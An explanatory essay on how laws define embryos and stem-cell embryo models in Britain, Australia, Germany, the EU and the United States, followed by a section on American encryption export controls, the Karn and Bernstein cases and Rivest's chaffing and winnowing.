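Stem-cell-based embryo models are grown from pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body, rather than from an egg and sperm. *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, a November 2024 review by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, describes the methods. Biologists have been able to take pluripotent stem cells from human embryos, usually ones left over from IVF, since 1998. Since a discovery in 2006, they have also been able to make these cells by reprogramming ordinary cells from skin or blood.

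In the right conditions, these stem cells arrange themselves into something like an embryo. Biologists choose the nutrients, the chemical signals and their timing, and the material on which the cells grow, and may add cells of the kind that form the placenta or yolk sac. The results are hard to predict. In 2021 a research group working on something else found structures resembling early embryos in its culture.

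The models vary a great deal:

- A blastoid resembles a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that implants in the womb about a week after fertilisation.
- A gastruloid resembles parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days, but lacks others, including the region where the brain develops.
- A model reported in 2023 showed some features of a complete embryo at 13 to 14 days.
- Some models deliberately leave out the tissues that would form a yolk sac and placenta.

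At the time of the review, nobody had successfully modelled the first four days of development, from the fertilised egg to a solid ball of cells. Researchers hope to study miscarriage, infertility and the effects of drugs in pregnancy using embryo models, which could be available in larger numbers than donated embryos.

Nobody is known to have transferred a human embryo model into a woman. Researchers have transferred monkey and cow blastoids into females of the same species and detected hormonal signs of early pregnancy. The blastoids either disintegrated within 20 days or did not develop further. Human blastoids often contain abnormal cells, and they have not fully reproduced the tissue that becomes the yolk sac.

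### Whether a model is a "live human embryo"

A model's cells are alive and human, so its legal status depends on the word "embryo", which the act does not explain. The HFEA currently holds that its licensing powers do not extend to embryo models. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics agrees that, for now, calling them embryos would strain the ordinary meaning of the word. Every model so far is incomplete, and none has shown anything like the normal potential to develop that Lord Millett referred to.

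Parliament, however, removed fertilisation from the definition so that the method of creation would no longer matter, and the HFEA argued in 2007 that what counts is "the nature of the embryo, and not the process by which it is created". It would be hard to argue under section 1(1)(a) that a model the same as an embryo in every important respect fell outside the act because it was grown from stem cells.

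The catch-all phrase in section 1(1)(b) covers an egg that is becoming an embryo, so it does not cover stem cells in a dish. A model would therefore come within the act only once it was an embryo. Making an embryo without a licence is an offence, but stem cells sometimes organise themselves in ways nobody planned, so a researcher might learn that a licence was needed only after an embryo had formed.

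Several groups have proposed tests for when a model should count as an embryo. Under a British code of practice, discussed below, a model would count once it "very likely has the potential to develop fully within a human host". This runs into the problem the select committee identified in 2007, because the direct way to establish such potential is an experiment the code forbids. A working group of the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology has suggested asking instead whether a model goes through the same steps as an embryo and whether similar models have led to live births in several other mammals. But the bioethicist Søren Holm has pointed out that human models will not necessarily lag behind those of other species.

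Researchers can also change a model's potential to become a baby by how they design it. The biologist Jacob Hanna told the newspaper El País in 2024 that if a model of a human fetus was controversial, he would make one without a heart or brain. This might remove much of what people object to. But a definition based on that potential could then exclude an advanced model with organs and a nervous system but no placenta, which many people would want supervised. A looser test based on resemblance to an embryo would cover simple models that raise few ethical questions.

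Some models could still come under the act without a new statute if the HFEA changed its mind, a court disagreed with it, or a minister used section 1(6). Australia's regulator has already decided that its law covers some models.

### Fourteen days from what?

In 1984, Mary Warnock's committee proposed the 14-day limit on keeping embryos. According to BioNews' *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*, the committee chose that limit partly because the embryo's three basic layers form at about that stage. The act's underlying limit is the appearance of the primitive streak. The 14-day count stands in for that event because scientists might disagree about whether they can see a streak, but anyone can count days.

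Since 2009 the 14-day period has begun on "the day on which the process of creating the embryo began". Under the original *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, it began on the day the gametes were mixed. Time in a freezer does not count. The new wording works well for cell nuclear replacement (CNR), because the process clearly begins on the day the scientist puts the new nucleus into the egg.

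The 14-day count works badly for an embryo model. The process of creating one might begin when a biologist puts the stem cells together, or when somebody reprograms a skin cell to make them, perhaps years earlier. The first answer is more sensible, but even then the count is a poor guide to how developed the model is. A culture can begin at a stage equivalent to day 21 or 28, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics observes, and it can contain some parts equivalent to day 7 and others equivalent to day 14. A model that started at the equivalent of day 21 could grow for nearly two weeks before reaching the 14-day limit. The rule's other limit, the appearance of the primitive streak, might not stop it either, because some models never form one.

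The 14-day limit is also being challenged for ordinary embryos. For decades it did not restrict research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in the laboratory. By 2016 researchers had reached 13 days, and some now destroy embryos at the limit only because the law requires it. The HFEA has recommended a longer limit, which would need an act of Parliament because existing powers let a minister tighten the rule by regulation but not relax it. But the limit applies only to live embryos. As the law firm Bristows explains in *Could research on 16-19 day human embryo provide insight into ban*, scientists in England could lawfully study an embryo past the limit because it was no longer alive and so fell under the law on human tissue.

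### The code of practice and the Nuffield Council's proposal

If embryo models are outside the act, very little law applies to growing them. The HFEA controls the use of a donated embryo only until its cells become a stem cell line, a population that keeps multiplying in the laboratory. A committee attached to the UK Stem Cell Bank then oversees research on the line, but not on lines made by reprogramming skin or blood cells. The law on human tissue requires consent for the original skin or blood sample but does not cover the resulting cell line. Medicines law would apply if somebody later wanted to treat patients. No statute expressly forbids placing an embryo model in a woman. A High Court ruling in November 2001 left cloned embryos in much the same position, although today's embryo models are much less likely to survive.

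In 2024, Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, researchers should submit every project to an oversight committee and enter it on a partly public register. The code forbids placing a human embryo model in the womb of a woman or an animal. The committee is to allow each project the shortest time that will answer its scientific question, and there is no general time limit. Roger Sturmey, who chaired the group that wrote the code, argued that no single limit could suit such different models.

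The code depends on universities and funders making compliance a condition of their support. Holm complained that it does not specify which ethical principles the committee should apply, so it may only give research an appearance of legitimacy. Participants in the project's public dialogue supported a voluntary code as a start, but widely agreed that legislation would be necessary later.

The Nuffield Council supported the code and went further. It wants Parliament to amend the act in three ways:

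- State that embryo models and embryos are distinct for regulatory purposes.
- Forbid the transfer of a human model into a woman or an animal.
- Allow a "regulatory sandbox", in which the regulator would supervise some research under lighter rules while learning what permanent rules should look like.

Meanwhile it suggested that the code rule out models that could feel pain or have awareness, models grown to explore pregnancy outside the body, and models of late-stage embryos that researchers have genetically altered to prevent pain or awareness. These limits depend on what a model can do or what it is for, so they avoid the problem of counting days.

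The Council argues for separate treatment mainly on practical grounds. If models became embryos in law as soon as they were equivalent to embryos, a regulator would have to identify when that happened. It could act too early and put harmless research under rules meant for something else, or act too late and leave troubling research unsupervised. The Council also expects many researchers to move abroad if Britain reclassifies their models, and thinks that even the possibility discourages investment.

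This proposal partly reverses the approach of the Law Lords in 2003 and Parliament in 2008, who decided that an embryo's origin should not determine whether the law protects it. The Council would distinguish models from embryos partly by the models' origin in stem cells and by what researchers intend to do with them. It accepts that models and embryos might one day be scientifically indistinguishable, but would still treat them differently in law. Under the code of practice, by contrast, a model with full potential should count as an embryo.

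The Council is persuasive about today's models, which are not embryos and do not fit embryo law. Its case is weaker for a future model that could become a baby, since it would be asking Parliament to treat two similar organisms differently mainly because of how they began. The Council replies that separate rules need not be weaker. Admixed embryos support this reply, since Parliament gave them their own category and regulated them strictly.

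Excluding embryo models from the definition would also be difficult to draft, because Parliament would have to define them, and the Council itself found no reliable boundary between embryo models and other structures grown from stem cells. Excluding everything that originates in stem cells would go too far. Biologists are trying to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, and have already bred mice with two biological fathers. A human embryo conceived from such eggs or sperm would also originate in stem cells, but it would come from fertilisation, and hardly anyone would call it a model.

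### Parliament in 2025 and 2026

The HFEA published proposals for reforming the act in November 2023, covering patient safety, consent, information about donors and scientific developments. Progress has been slow. In July 2025 a backbench MP introduced a bill about online fertility companies, which the act does not cover. Westminster Brief's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Regulation)* reports her saying that the government had given her no firm commitment to change the law.

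The House of Lords debated the whole subject on 4 June 2026. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, asked for reform on patient protection, online and other new services, and the power to fine clinics, but asked for nothing on embryo models. The HFEA may have put its most urgent problems first, since it deals with clinics and patients every day.

Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, did raise embryo models in the debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces in *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). She said that the law should embed the voluntary code and develop a distinct way of regulating the models, and she asked for a select committee and a draft bill. Baroness Blake replied for the government that there was no time to reform the act in the current session, though ministers were considering options. They were still considering them on 1 July, according to Westminster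 Brief's *IVF Treatment* (2026).

In a briefing that June, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics repeated its three requests on embryo models. It was due to publish a report on the 14-day rule in autumn 2026.

### Why ministers have not used the power to extend

The official text of section 1, as it stood in June 2024, lists no regulations under section 1(6). The Nuffield report of that November mentions none either, and treats the use of the power on embryo models as a future possibility. Ministers do not seem to have explained why they have not used the power, but its design suggests several reasons.

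The power is blunt, because if a minister specified blastoids as embryos, the rest of the act would apply to them, including the requirement for a licence and a 14-day limit that makes little sense for them. A minister can also use regulations only to bring models within the definition, whereas the Nuffield Council wants Parliament to put them outside it. And a minister would have to describe the models to be covered while scientists disagree about how to classify them.

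Ministers have used another power in the act. The 2008 amendments allowed regulations to add to the list of permitted eggs and embryos so that women with mitochondrial disease might one day have healthy children using a donor's mitochondria. The government did this in *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015*, which came into force that October. Parliament had this technique in mind in 2008, and patients and doctors wanted permission to use it. Section 1(6), by contrast, is for techniques that nobody has foreseen, and using it would mainly impose restrictions that researchers do not want.

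The power could still be useful. If a laboratory announced that it was about to place a human blastoid in a woman, a minister could propose regulations that define blastoids as embryos, and the transfer would be a crime once both Houses approved them. Closing a similar gap in 2001 required a new act. The Nuffield Council worries about this kind of hurried reaction, because every laboratory working on blastoids would also suddenly need a licence.

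## Embryo definitions in Australia, Germany, the European Union and the United States

In June 2020 scientists at Monash University in Melbourne contacted the committee that licenses embryo research in Australia. While reprogramming adult skin cells, they had ended up with blastoids, which they called iBlastoids, and they asked how the law applied to their work. The British regulator treats such models as outside its act. The Australian committee applied a different definition and had decided by October that iBlastoids were human embryos.

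### Australia: potential to reach two weeks

The *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* made it an offence to create a "human embryo clone". In 2006 the Australian Parliament decided to allow cloning for research under licence, and at the same time it adopted a new definition of an embryo. The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), which the licensing committee belongs to, sets out the wording in *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023). An embryo is "a discrete entity", less than eight weeks into its development, that has arisen in one of two ways:

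- from the first cell division after a human sperm has fertilised a human egg; or
- from "any other process that initiates organised development of a biological entity", if the entity has a human nuclear genome (altered or not) and the potential to reach "the stage at which the primitive streak appears".

The second part is a result-based definition that, unlike the British catch-all phrase, does not require an egg. It also avoids two problems that troubled British regulators. It mentions only the nuclear genome, so nobody has to ask whether an animal egg's mitochondria make an embryo less than human. And it requires only the potential to reach a stage about two weeks after fertilisation, which scientists could in principle observe in a dish, without putting anything in a womb.

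In guidance for researchers, the NHMRC explains how the committee applies each element. An iBlastoid had an inner clump of cells like those that form the body, a cavity, and an outer layer like the one that helps form the placenta. The committee accepts that a model can have enough potential even if it would never form a primitive streak, because the act refers to a stage of development, not to the streak itself. The laboratory had not grown any iBlastoid beyond 11 days, so the committee presumably had to infer this potential from the structure.

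The committee found "organised development" harder to interpret. The term requires cells to be organised in space or time and to form "an intact conceptus", meaning something that could develop all the parts of a normal embryo, including the amnion and placenta. In 2023 the committee considered a gastruloid that had the three basic layers of the body but lacked some of the supporting tissues. It concluded that this model was not an embryo and needed no embryo research licence.

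The committee added the phrase "intact conceptus", which is not in the statutory definition, by reading the act purposively. The English Court of Appeal took the same approach to cloned embryos, but here the added words narrow the law. Somewhat oddly, a blastoid needs a licence while a gastruloid resembling a later stage does not. The committee says that its reading allows useful research and that it is particularly important to rule out any prospect of sentience. But a model's ability to grow a placenta is little indication of whether it could become sentient.

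The committee has handled the time limit more neatly. Australian law forbids developing an embryo outside the body for more than 14 days, which causes the same problem for embryo models as the British rule. The committee therefore lets embryos created without fertilisation develop only to a stage equivalent to an ordinary embryo at 14 days, however many days that takes. This suits the purpose of the rule, but researchers must judge molecular features instead of just counting days.

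Many stem cell scientists think that blastoids should not count as embryos. Science Times (2021) reported that the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which publishes guidelines for the field, did not consider iBlastoids comparable to living human embryos and left them out of its 14-day review. A group led by the biologist Nicolas Rivron later suggested defining an embryo by its potential to form a fetus. According to BioNews' *New legal definition of embryo proposed*, this would exclude every stem cell model that existed at the time.

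This objection is strong biologically, since nobody has shown that a blastoid could become a fetus, but it is much weaker as a reading of the Australian act, which covers only the first two weeks of development. The scientists are really disagreeing with the Parliament of 2006, which set the threshold so low. The NHMRC made a similar point when it replied that the committee must apply Australian law, and that the ISSCR itself tells researchers in its guidelines to follow local law.

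The definition covered iBlastoids without amendment, but the decision still delayed the research. The laboratory agreed in July 2020 to stop making them. The committee then had to design a new application form for embryos created without fertilisation, and it issued a licence only on 19 October 2022, 27 months after the work stopped. A later version, the NHMRC's *Licence 309729 version 5* (2024), permits the laboratory to look for other ways to make iBlastoids and to derive stem cells from them. Blastoids still need a licence under the current guidance, and the committee decides on other models case by case. The *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* (2022) provides for a review of its operation every seven years.

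### Germany: a fertilised egg and the "same" genes

Germany passed its Embryo Protection Act in 1990, the same year as the British act, and also wrote it with fertilisation in mind. *Stammzellforschung* (2014), by Germany's national ethics council, the Deutscher Ethikrat, quotes the two important sections. Under section 8, a fertilised human egg capable of development "already" (*bereits*) counts as an embryo from the moment the nuclei fuse. So does any totipotent cell taken from an embryo, meaning one that could develop into a whole individual. Section 6 bans cloning, on penalty of up to five years in prison. It applies to anyone who artificially causes a human embryo to arise with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus, or a living or dead person.

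After the birth of Dolly the sheep, German lawyers were unsure whether this ban covered CNR, because they doubted whether the product was an embryo under section 8 and whether its genetic information was the "same". The federal government answered yes to both questions in a 1998 report to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament.

The first dispute in Germany is about the meaning of "already". Most commentators think it works like "also", so that a fertilised egg is one kind of embryo and others are possible. Their opponents say it refers only to time, so that fertilisation is the only starting point the law recognises. In the British case, by contrast, Lord Bingham widened the definition by reading "where" as a reference to time.

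The German government's best argument was that section 6, the cloning ban, mentions living and dead people. Splitting an embryo can produce a twin of another embryo, but only cell nuclear replacement (CNR) could produce a genetic copy of an adult or a dead person, so the legislature must have meant the ban to cover CNR. The wording of the British ban did not support the same argument, because it described one method of cloning and did not specify whom the clone would resemble.

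The second dispute concerns the egg's mitochondria. A clone made by CNR gets most of its mitochondria from the egg, so unless the same woman supplies both cells, it differs slightly from the person it copies. In 1997 the commentator Ingo Hansmann argued that this difference meant the ban could not apply.

The government replied that the difference was tiny. It counted 13 mitochondrial genes against roughly 100,000 in the whole human genome, or between 0.01 and 0.02 per cent. Geneticists have since reduced the total to about 20,000, which raises the share to about 0.07 per cent but does not affect the argument. The government also relied on the wording of the act, which requires *gleiche* genetic information (information of the same kind) rather than *dieselbe* (the very same information). English mostly does not make this distinction.

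Critics answer that counting genes is the wrong test. The Deutscher Ethikrat reports their argument that mitochondrial genes interact closely with those in the nucleus and can cause severe disease when mutated. This is true, but it does not show that the ban should fail. A law against copying people would achieve very little if it did not cover copies with someone else's mitochondria, and the government's reading is surely closer to what the legislature wanted.

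The government was much less confident about deliberately altered clones. If a scientist makes enough changes to the genes in a skin cell's nucleus before putting it into an egg, the embryo no longer has the same genetic information as anyone, so the cloning ban does not apply. A separate ban on altering inherited DNA does not apply either, because a skin cell is not a reproductive cell and the process involves no fertilisation. The report concluded that a researcher could make any number of human embryos this way without committing a crime, and called this a serious gap.

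Moving the threshold would not solve this. The report discusses whether a 10 per cent difference would be enough to stop an embryo being a clone, and whether the number of changed genes matters more than which genes they are. It gives no non-arbitrary answer, and prosecutors in 1998 could not have measured the difference anyway. Natural mutation also causes difficulties. The report mentions about a dozen pairs of identical twins worldwide in which one twin is male and the other female because of a chromosome mutation.

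The act's timing rule is also hard to apply to CNR. For the first 24 hours, the act presumes that a newly fertilised egg can divide, because nobody can tell at once whether it will. In CNR this period has no identifiable start, because scientists cannot tell that the egg has reprogrammed the new nucleus until the cell divides.

The German government recommended replacing the test of "same genetic information" with a ban on creating a human embryo in any way other than the direct fertilisation of a human egg by a human sperm. This would have defined the offence by technique instead of result, the reverse of the usual advice for fast-changing technology. But because the ban named only the permitted method, it would also have covered edited clones and split embryos. British law has taken the same approach since 2001, but only for embryos placed in a womb, while the German proposal would have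 banned even creating them.

The government also had a constitutional reason to want a new text. Article 103(2) of the German constitution requires criminal offences to be clearly defined, which limits how broadly judges can interpret them. The "strained" reading that the Court of Appeal in London was willing to adopt would be a risky basis for a German prosecution.

The Bundestag did not adopt the proposal. In 2014, 16 years after the report, the Deutscher Ethikrat described both disputes as unresolved. It saw no urgent need for legislation but asked for clearer definitions. It also pointed out that Germany's law on importing and using stem cells has a second definition, which covers any human totipotent cell however it arose. A cloned embryo therefore undoubtedly counts as an embryo when someone imports stem cells taken from it, but only arguably when someone makes it. Lexmea's online copy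 of the *Embryonenschutzgesetz* from April 2026 still has the old wording about the "same" genetic information.

### The European Union: a court corrects itself

The European Union's 1998 directive on biotechnology forbids patents on uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes but does not define "human embryo". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had to define the term in *Brüstle* (2011). Greenpeace had challenged a patent held by Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist, that involved nerve cells grown from embryonic stem cells.

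The court wanted a broad meaning that would be the same in every member state. It held that "human embryo" covered a fertilised egg, an egg given a new nucleus by CNR, and an unfertilised egg stimulated to divide by itself (a parthenote). Its test for unfertilised eggs was whether they could begin the process of development of a human being.

This was factually wrong for parthenotes. A parthenote can divide for several days, but it cannot become a baby because it has no DNA from a father, and some genes that an embryo needs work only in the copy that comes from the father. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Patentability of biotechnological inventions before the CJEU* (2014) quotes a later explanation by Pedro Cruz Villalón, the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules. He thought the submissions in *Brüstle* had given the court the impression that all three organisms could develop into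 a human being.

A British case led to the correction. Because of *Brüstle*, the patent office had refused two patent applications involving parthenotes from the International Stem Cell Corporation, and the company appealed to the High Court. The High Court asked the Court of Justice whether parthenotes were embryos if they were not capable of becoming human beings (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014). On 18 December 2014, three years and two months after *Brüstle*, the Court of Justice answered that such parthenotes were not embryos.

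The ruling changed the test from whether development can begin to whether it can produce a human being. A parthenote is not an embryo, according to the ruling as quoted in IPPT's *Unfertilized human ovum must have capacity of developing into a human being* (2014), if "in the light of current scientific knowledge" it does not in itself have "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being". National courts decide whether it has that capacity. The German court that referred *Brüstle* had already taken a fairly narrow view of what counts as an embryo. BioNews reports that it allowed an amended version of Brüstle's patent because embryonic stem cells cannot become a human being on their own.

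The phrase about current knowledge lets the definition change without an amendment, since an organism that was not an embryo in 2014 could become one in law if biologists learned how to bring it to term. Minssen and Nordberg, two legal scholars, point to genetic modification as one way this could happen. They read the judgment as allowing patents on parthenotes that have not been modified to gain the capacity to develop into a human being. The words "in itself" also leave some room for argument, because even an ordinary embryo needs a womb. Still, the court corrected its error fairly easily because it had defined embryos by what they could do. It needed only better evidence and a stricter test, whereas changing a list of techniques would have required a new directive.

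### The United States: "any other means"

American federal law controls embryo research mainly by refusing to pay for it. In 1994 an expert panel recommended that the government fund some research on embryos, including embryos created for the purpose. Congress responded with the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a condition attached to a spending bill. It forbids using federal health funds to create human embryos for research, or for research that destroys them. Congress has renewed it every year since 1996. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, prints the version for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September in its *Notice of Legislative Mandates in Effect for FY 2026* (2026).

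The rider counts as an embryo any organism "derived by fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means" from certain human cells. This is the broadest catch-all phrase in the texts discussed here, but the 1996 version had a limit that its drafters probably did not notice. *Reconstructing Embryos*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, reproduces that version, which covered only organisms derived from "one or more human gametes" (eggs or sperm). CNR uses an egg, so the wording covered a cloned embryo, but it would not have covered a blastoid grown from reprogrammed skin cells, even with the phrase "any other means".

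Congress later added "or human diploid cells", which are cells with two sets of chromosomes, like nearly all cells in the body. The 2009 version quoted in *Sherley v. Sebelius* includes these words. They also happen to cover blastoids, which the British phrase "any other process" still does not cover because it applies only to eggs.

Because almost every human cell is now covered, whether something counts as an embryo depends mostly on the word "organism". Under President Clinton, health department lawyers used that word to argue that stem cells were not embryos, because a stem cell is not a whole body. A later lawsuit over President Obama's funding rules concerned the word "research" instead. The courts let NIH pay for work on stem cells that others had taken from embryos. They accepted the agency's reading as reasonable and noted that Congress knew about it when it renewed the rider unchanged.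 In 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the general rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so NIH could expect less deference in a future dispute over "organism".

NIH has avoided a general ruling on embryo models. Its head of science policy, Carrie Wolinetz, wrote in *A Quick Word About Human Embryo Model Systems* (2019) that whether NIH could fund research on them "depends". Her 2021 post *Sharing Our Current Thinking* lists what the agency considers, including which cell types a model contains, whether they sit where they would in an embryo, and whether the model can progress to the next stage. NIH then estimates the model's likely potential to develop. Wolinetz acknowledged that the conclusive test would be to grow the model in a womb, which NIH would never support.

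*Reconstructing Embryos* argues for a clearer rule, under which a model would count as an embryo only if it could survive in a womb. It contends that Congress was mainly worried about viable embryos, and that the federal ban on funding human cloning would cover any model that became viable. The policy is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the rider's text, which refers to "any organism" and does not mention viability. The rider also names parthenogenesis, so Congress apparently meant to include at least some organisms that could never be born.

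### One blastoid under four laws

Suppose a laboratory makes a blastoid from an adult's reprogrammed skin cells, much like the ones from Monash, and grows it for ten days.

Australia classes a blastoid as an embryo. A laboratory working with one needs a licence and must stop before the blastoid develops past the stage an ordinary embryo reaches at 14 days.

A blastoid is probably not an embryo under the European patent directive. The 2014 ruling was about unfertilised eggs, and a blastoid was never an egg, but a court would most likely apply the same test of whether it has the capacity to become a human being. No blastoid is known to have that capacity, so the directive's embryo exclusion should not prevent a patent.

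In the United States, the laboratory may do the work with private money unless state law forbids it. The blastoid satisfies the part of the definition about diploid cells and "any other means", so eligibility for a federal grant depends on whether NIH considers it an organism. NIH's list of questions suggests that a blastoid, which has both the inner cells and the supporting ones, would be less likely to qualify than a gastruloid.

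German law is the least predictable. The blastoid did not come from a fertilised egg, so under the narrow reading of section 8 it is not an embryo, regardless of its ability to develop. Under the prevailing reading, how it was made does not matter, and the Deutscher Ethikrat says that this reading would logically extend to a cluster of cells that did not grow from a single totipotent cell. But the cluster would have to be able to develop as an embryo does, and present blastoids seem unable to do so.

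Biologists may well close that distance. The stem cell biologist Knoepfler (2026), in *6 key dilemmas as human embryo models get ever closer to the real thing*, finds some of the newest models unsettlingly similar to human embryos. If one proved fully capable of development, its maker in Germany could not use the mitochondrial argument, because a reprogrammed skin cell keeps its own mitochondria and the model would therefore match its donor more closely than Dolly matched hers. On the prevailing reading, making it would be cloning, punishable by up to five years in prison.

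## American export controls on encryption, from munitions to key lengths

Most of the embryo laws ran into trouble because they described a technique. American export controls on encryption were at first defined by result, covering anything that could keep information secret, however it worked. New techniques still caused trouble, mostly through one of the exemptions, and during the 1990s officials came to rely on a measured threshold, key length.

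The United States restricted encryption exports because its intelligence agencies read foreign communications. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit quotes a State Department official who said that the spread of cryptographic products would help foreign intelligence targets keep vital information from the U.S. government. The restriction cost American businesses little while armies and embassies were the main users of encryption. By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and private citizens wanted it too, and many of these customers were abroad.

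### The munitions list entry

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president designate items as "defense articles", which together make up the United States Munitions List. Exporting one requires a licence from the State Department. The list includes tanks and body armour, and in the early 1990s it also included most encryption. Category XIII(b)(1) covered cryptographic equipment and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", as quoted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, a 1996 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

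This definition does not mention keys or any particular cipher, so it would cover a cipher invented later without amendment. It also takes no account of strength, so it covers even a cipher that a schoolchild could break, since that cipher has some capability of maintaining secrecy from some people.

The drafters added exceptions because the definition covered too much. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, reprints the entry, whose first exception covered products that could only decrypt, and only to let copy-protected software run. *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, mentions others for cash machines and some mass-market software. Another exception covered products limited to authentication, provided they encrypted only what authentication required.

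Authentication means checking who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the message and the key to calculate a short number, the message authentication code (MAC), and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the numbers match. The message stays readable. A bank needs authentication to stop forged payment orders, and an intelligence agency can still read the orders, so the exemption seemed to have no downside for the government.

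### A book and a disk

In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export the first edition of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. Part Five of the book prints the source code for several ciphers. The department answered within three weeks that the book was not subject to its export controls. Karn then submitted a floppy disk containing the code from Part Five, and the department designated the disk a defense article.

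In its letter to Karn, the State Department noted that each program on the disk had its own file and that a user could easily compile it into a form a computer can run. In the State Department's *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, government lawyers added that Karn had admitted the code was only a few steps from a working encryption program. But a reader of the book could also produce a working program by typing in the code or scanning the pages. This took more work than using the disk, and the entry gave no guidance on how much work was enough to put code outside its scope.

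The department's letter also listed the contents of the disk. They included modern ciphers such as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the sixteenth-century Vigenère cipher, and Enigma, whose messages the Allies read during the Second World War. The disk also contained MD5, which computes a kind of fingerprint of a file rather than encrypting it. The wording would have allowed the department to classify a program for Enigma alone as a munition, but the department was judging the disk as a whole and never made that decision.

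Karn also argued that the code was already in the public domain. The regulations exempted published information, but the government replied that this exemption applied only to "technical data", which in its view did not include cryptographic software. The State Department (1995) refused his last internal appeal that June, and he sued in September.

Judge Charles Richey ruled against Karn on 22 March 1996. The act bars courts from reviewing the designation of defense articles. Karn argued that this bar covered only the published list, so a court could still decide whether his disk was on it. Richey called this reading "strained and unreasonable", because deciding which products the list covers is part of designating them. He also rejected Karn's argument that the controls violated his right to free speech. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the regulations had changed.

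On Richey's view, American judges could not overrule the government's reading of the munitions list, as British judges could with the word "embryo". This made it unusually hard for a new product to fall outside the definition, because an official could decide that the list covered it and the exporter could not ask a court whether the official had read the entry correctly.

### Bernstein and the cost of discretion

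Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, found out how uncertain this could be for an applicant. He had designed Snuffle, an encryption system built from a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output from which nobody can work out the input. People mainly used these functions to check data for errors and make digital signatures, but Bernstein showed how to turn one into a cipher.

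In June 1992 the mathematician Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption algorithm, and the department said that he did. He asked again about five separate items, one of them an academic paper, and in October 1993 it replied that all five were defense articles. He had good reason to think that he needed an arms export licence for the paper until June 1995, when, after he had sued, the department wrote that it had meant only the two computer programs and that the paper did not appear to be subject to control.

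Bernstein argued that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The district court agreed in December 1996 and held that source code is speech. By then the Commerce Department was about to take over encryption export licensing, so he challenged its rules as well. On 6 May 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. It objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them "boundless discretion".

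On 30 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government rewrote the regulations before that panel ruled. Still, the litigation showed that the munitions entry's broad wording and unreviewable decisions, which kept new techniques from making it obsolete, also made it vulnerable under the First Amendment.

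### Secrecy without encryption

In *Chaffing and Winnowing*, Rivest (1998) described a neater attack on the authentication exemption, a way for two people to communicate secretly using only authentication. Ron Rivest is a cryptographer at MIT and the "R" in RSA. The method's name comes from farming, where winnowing separates grain from chaff.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a message of two bits, 1 and then 0. They share an authentication key.

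1. Alice puts each bit in its own packet, numbers the packets, and attaches an authentication code that she calculates from the packet and the key. Anyone who intercepts the packets at this point can read the message.
2. Charles, who runs a computer that the packets pass through, adds a false packet for each serial number. It contains the opposite bit and a random number in place of the code. Charles doesn't know the key, and doesn't need it, because he wants his codes to be wrong.
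3. Bob's software calculates the correct code for every packet and throws away those that do not match. Ordinary communication software does this anyway.

With short codes invented for the example, four packets travel from Charles to Bob:

| Serial number | Bit | Code attached | Code Bob calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17746 | 70921 | Bob discards it |
| 1 | 1 | 48213 | 48213 | Bob keeps it |
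| 2 | 0 | 90557 | 90557 | Bob keeps it |
| 2 | 1 | 63390 | 25108 | Bob discards it |

Bob reads 1, 0. An eavesdropper sees only the first three columns, so for all she knows the message could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. To do better than guessing, she would have to get the key or break the authentication formula. Real codes are much longer than five digits. With 64-bit codes, the chance that Charles accidentally makes a valid packet is about one in 18 billion billion.

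This version is wasteful, since each packet needs about 100 bits to carry one bit of the message. Rivest therefore suggested first putting a long message through a "package transform", which uses no key. Anyone who has the whole result can undo it, but someone missing any part of it can recover none of the message. Alice would cut the packaged message into blocks of 1,024 bits and authenticate each one. A million-bit message makes about 1,000 blocks. If Charles adds a false block at 100 of the serial numbers, the eavesdropper has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to try, but the transmission grows by only about a tenth.

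Nobody in Rivest's scheme encrypts anything. Alice's program adds authentication codes, and Rivest noted that software of this kind got export approval automatically. Charles's program adds random packets and has no secret key that the police could demand. Alice and Bob might not even want secrecy or know that Charles is providing it. A few days after Rivest published the idea, Markoff (1998) wrote in the New York Times article *New Method To Veil Data Could Upstage Export Policy* that it could circumvent the government's export rules.

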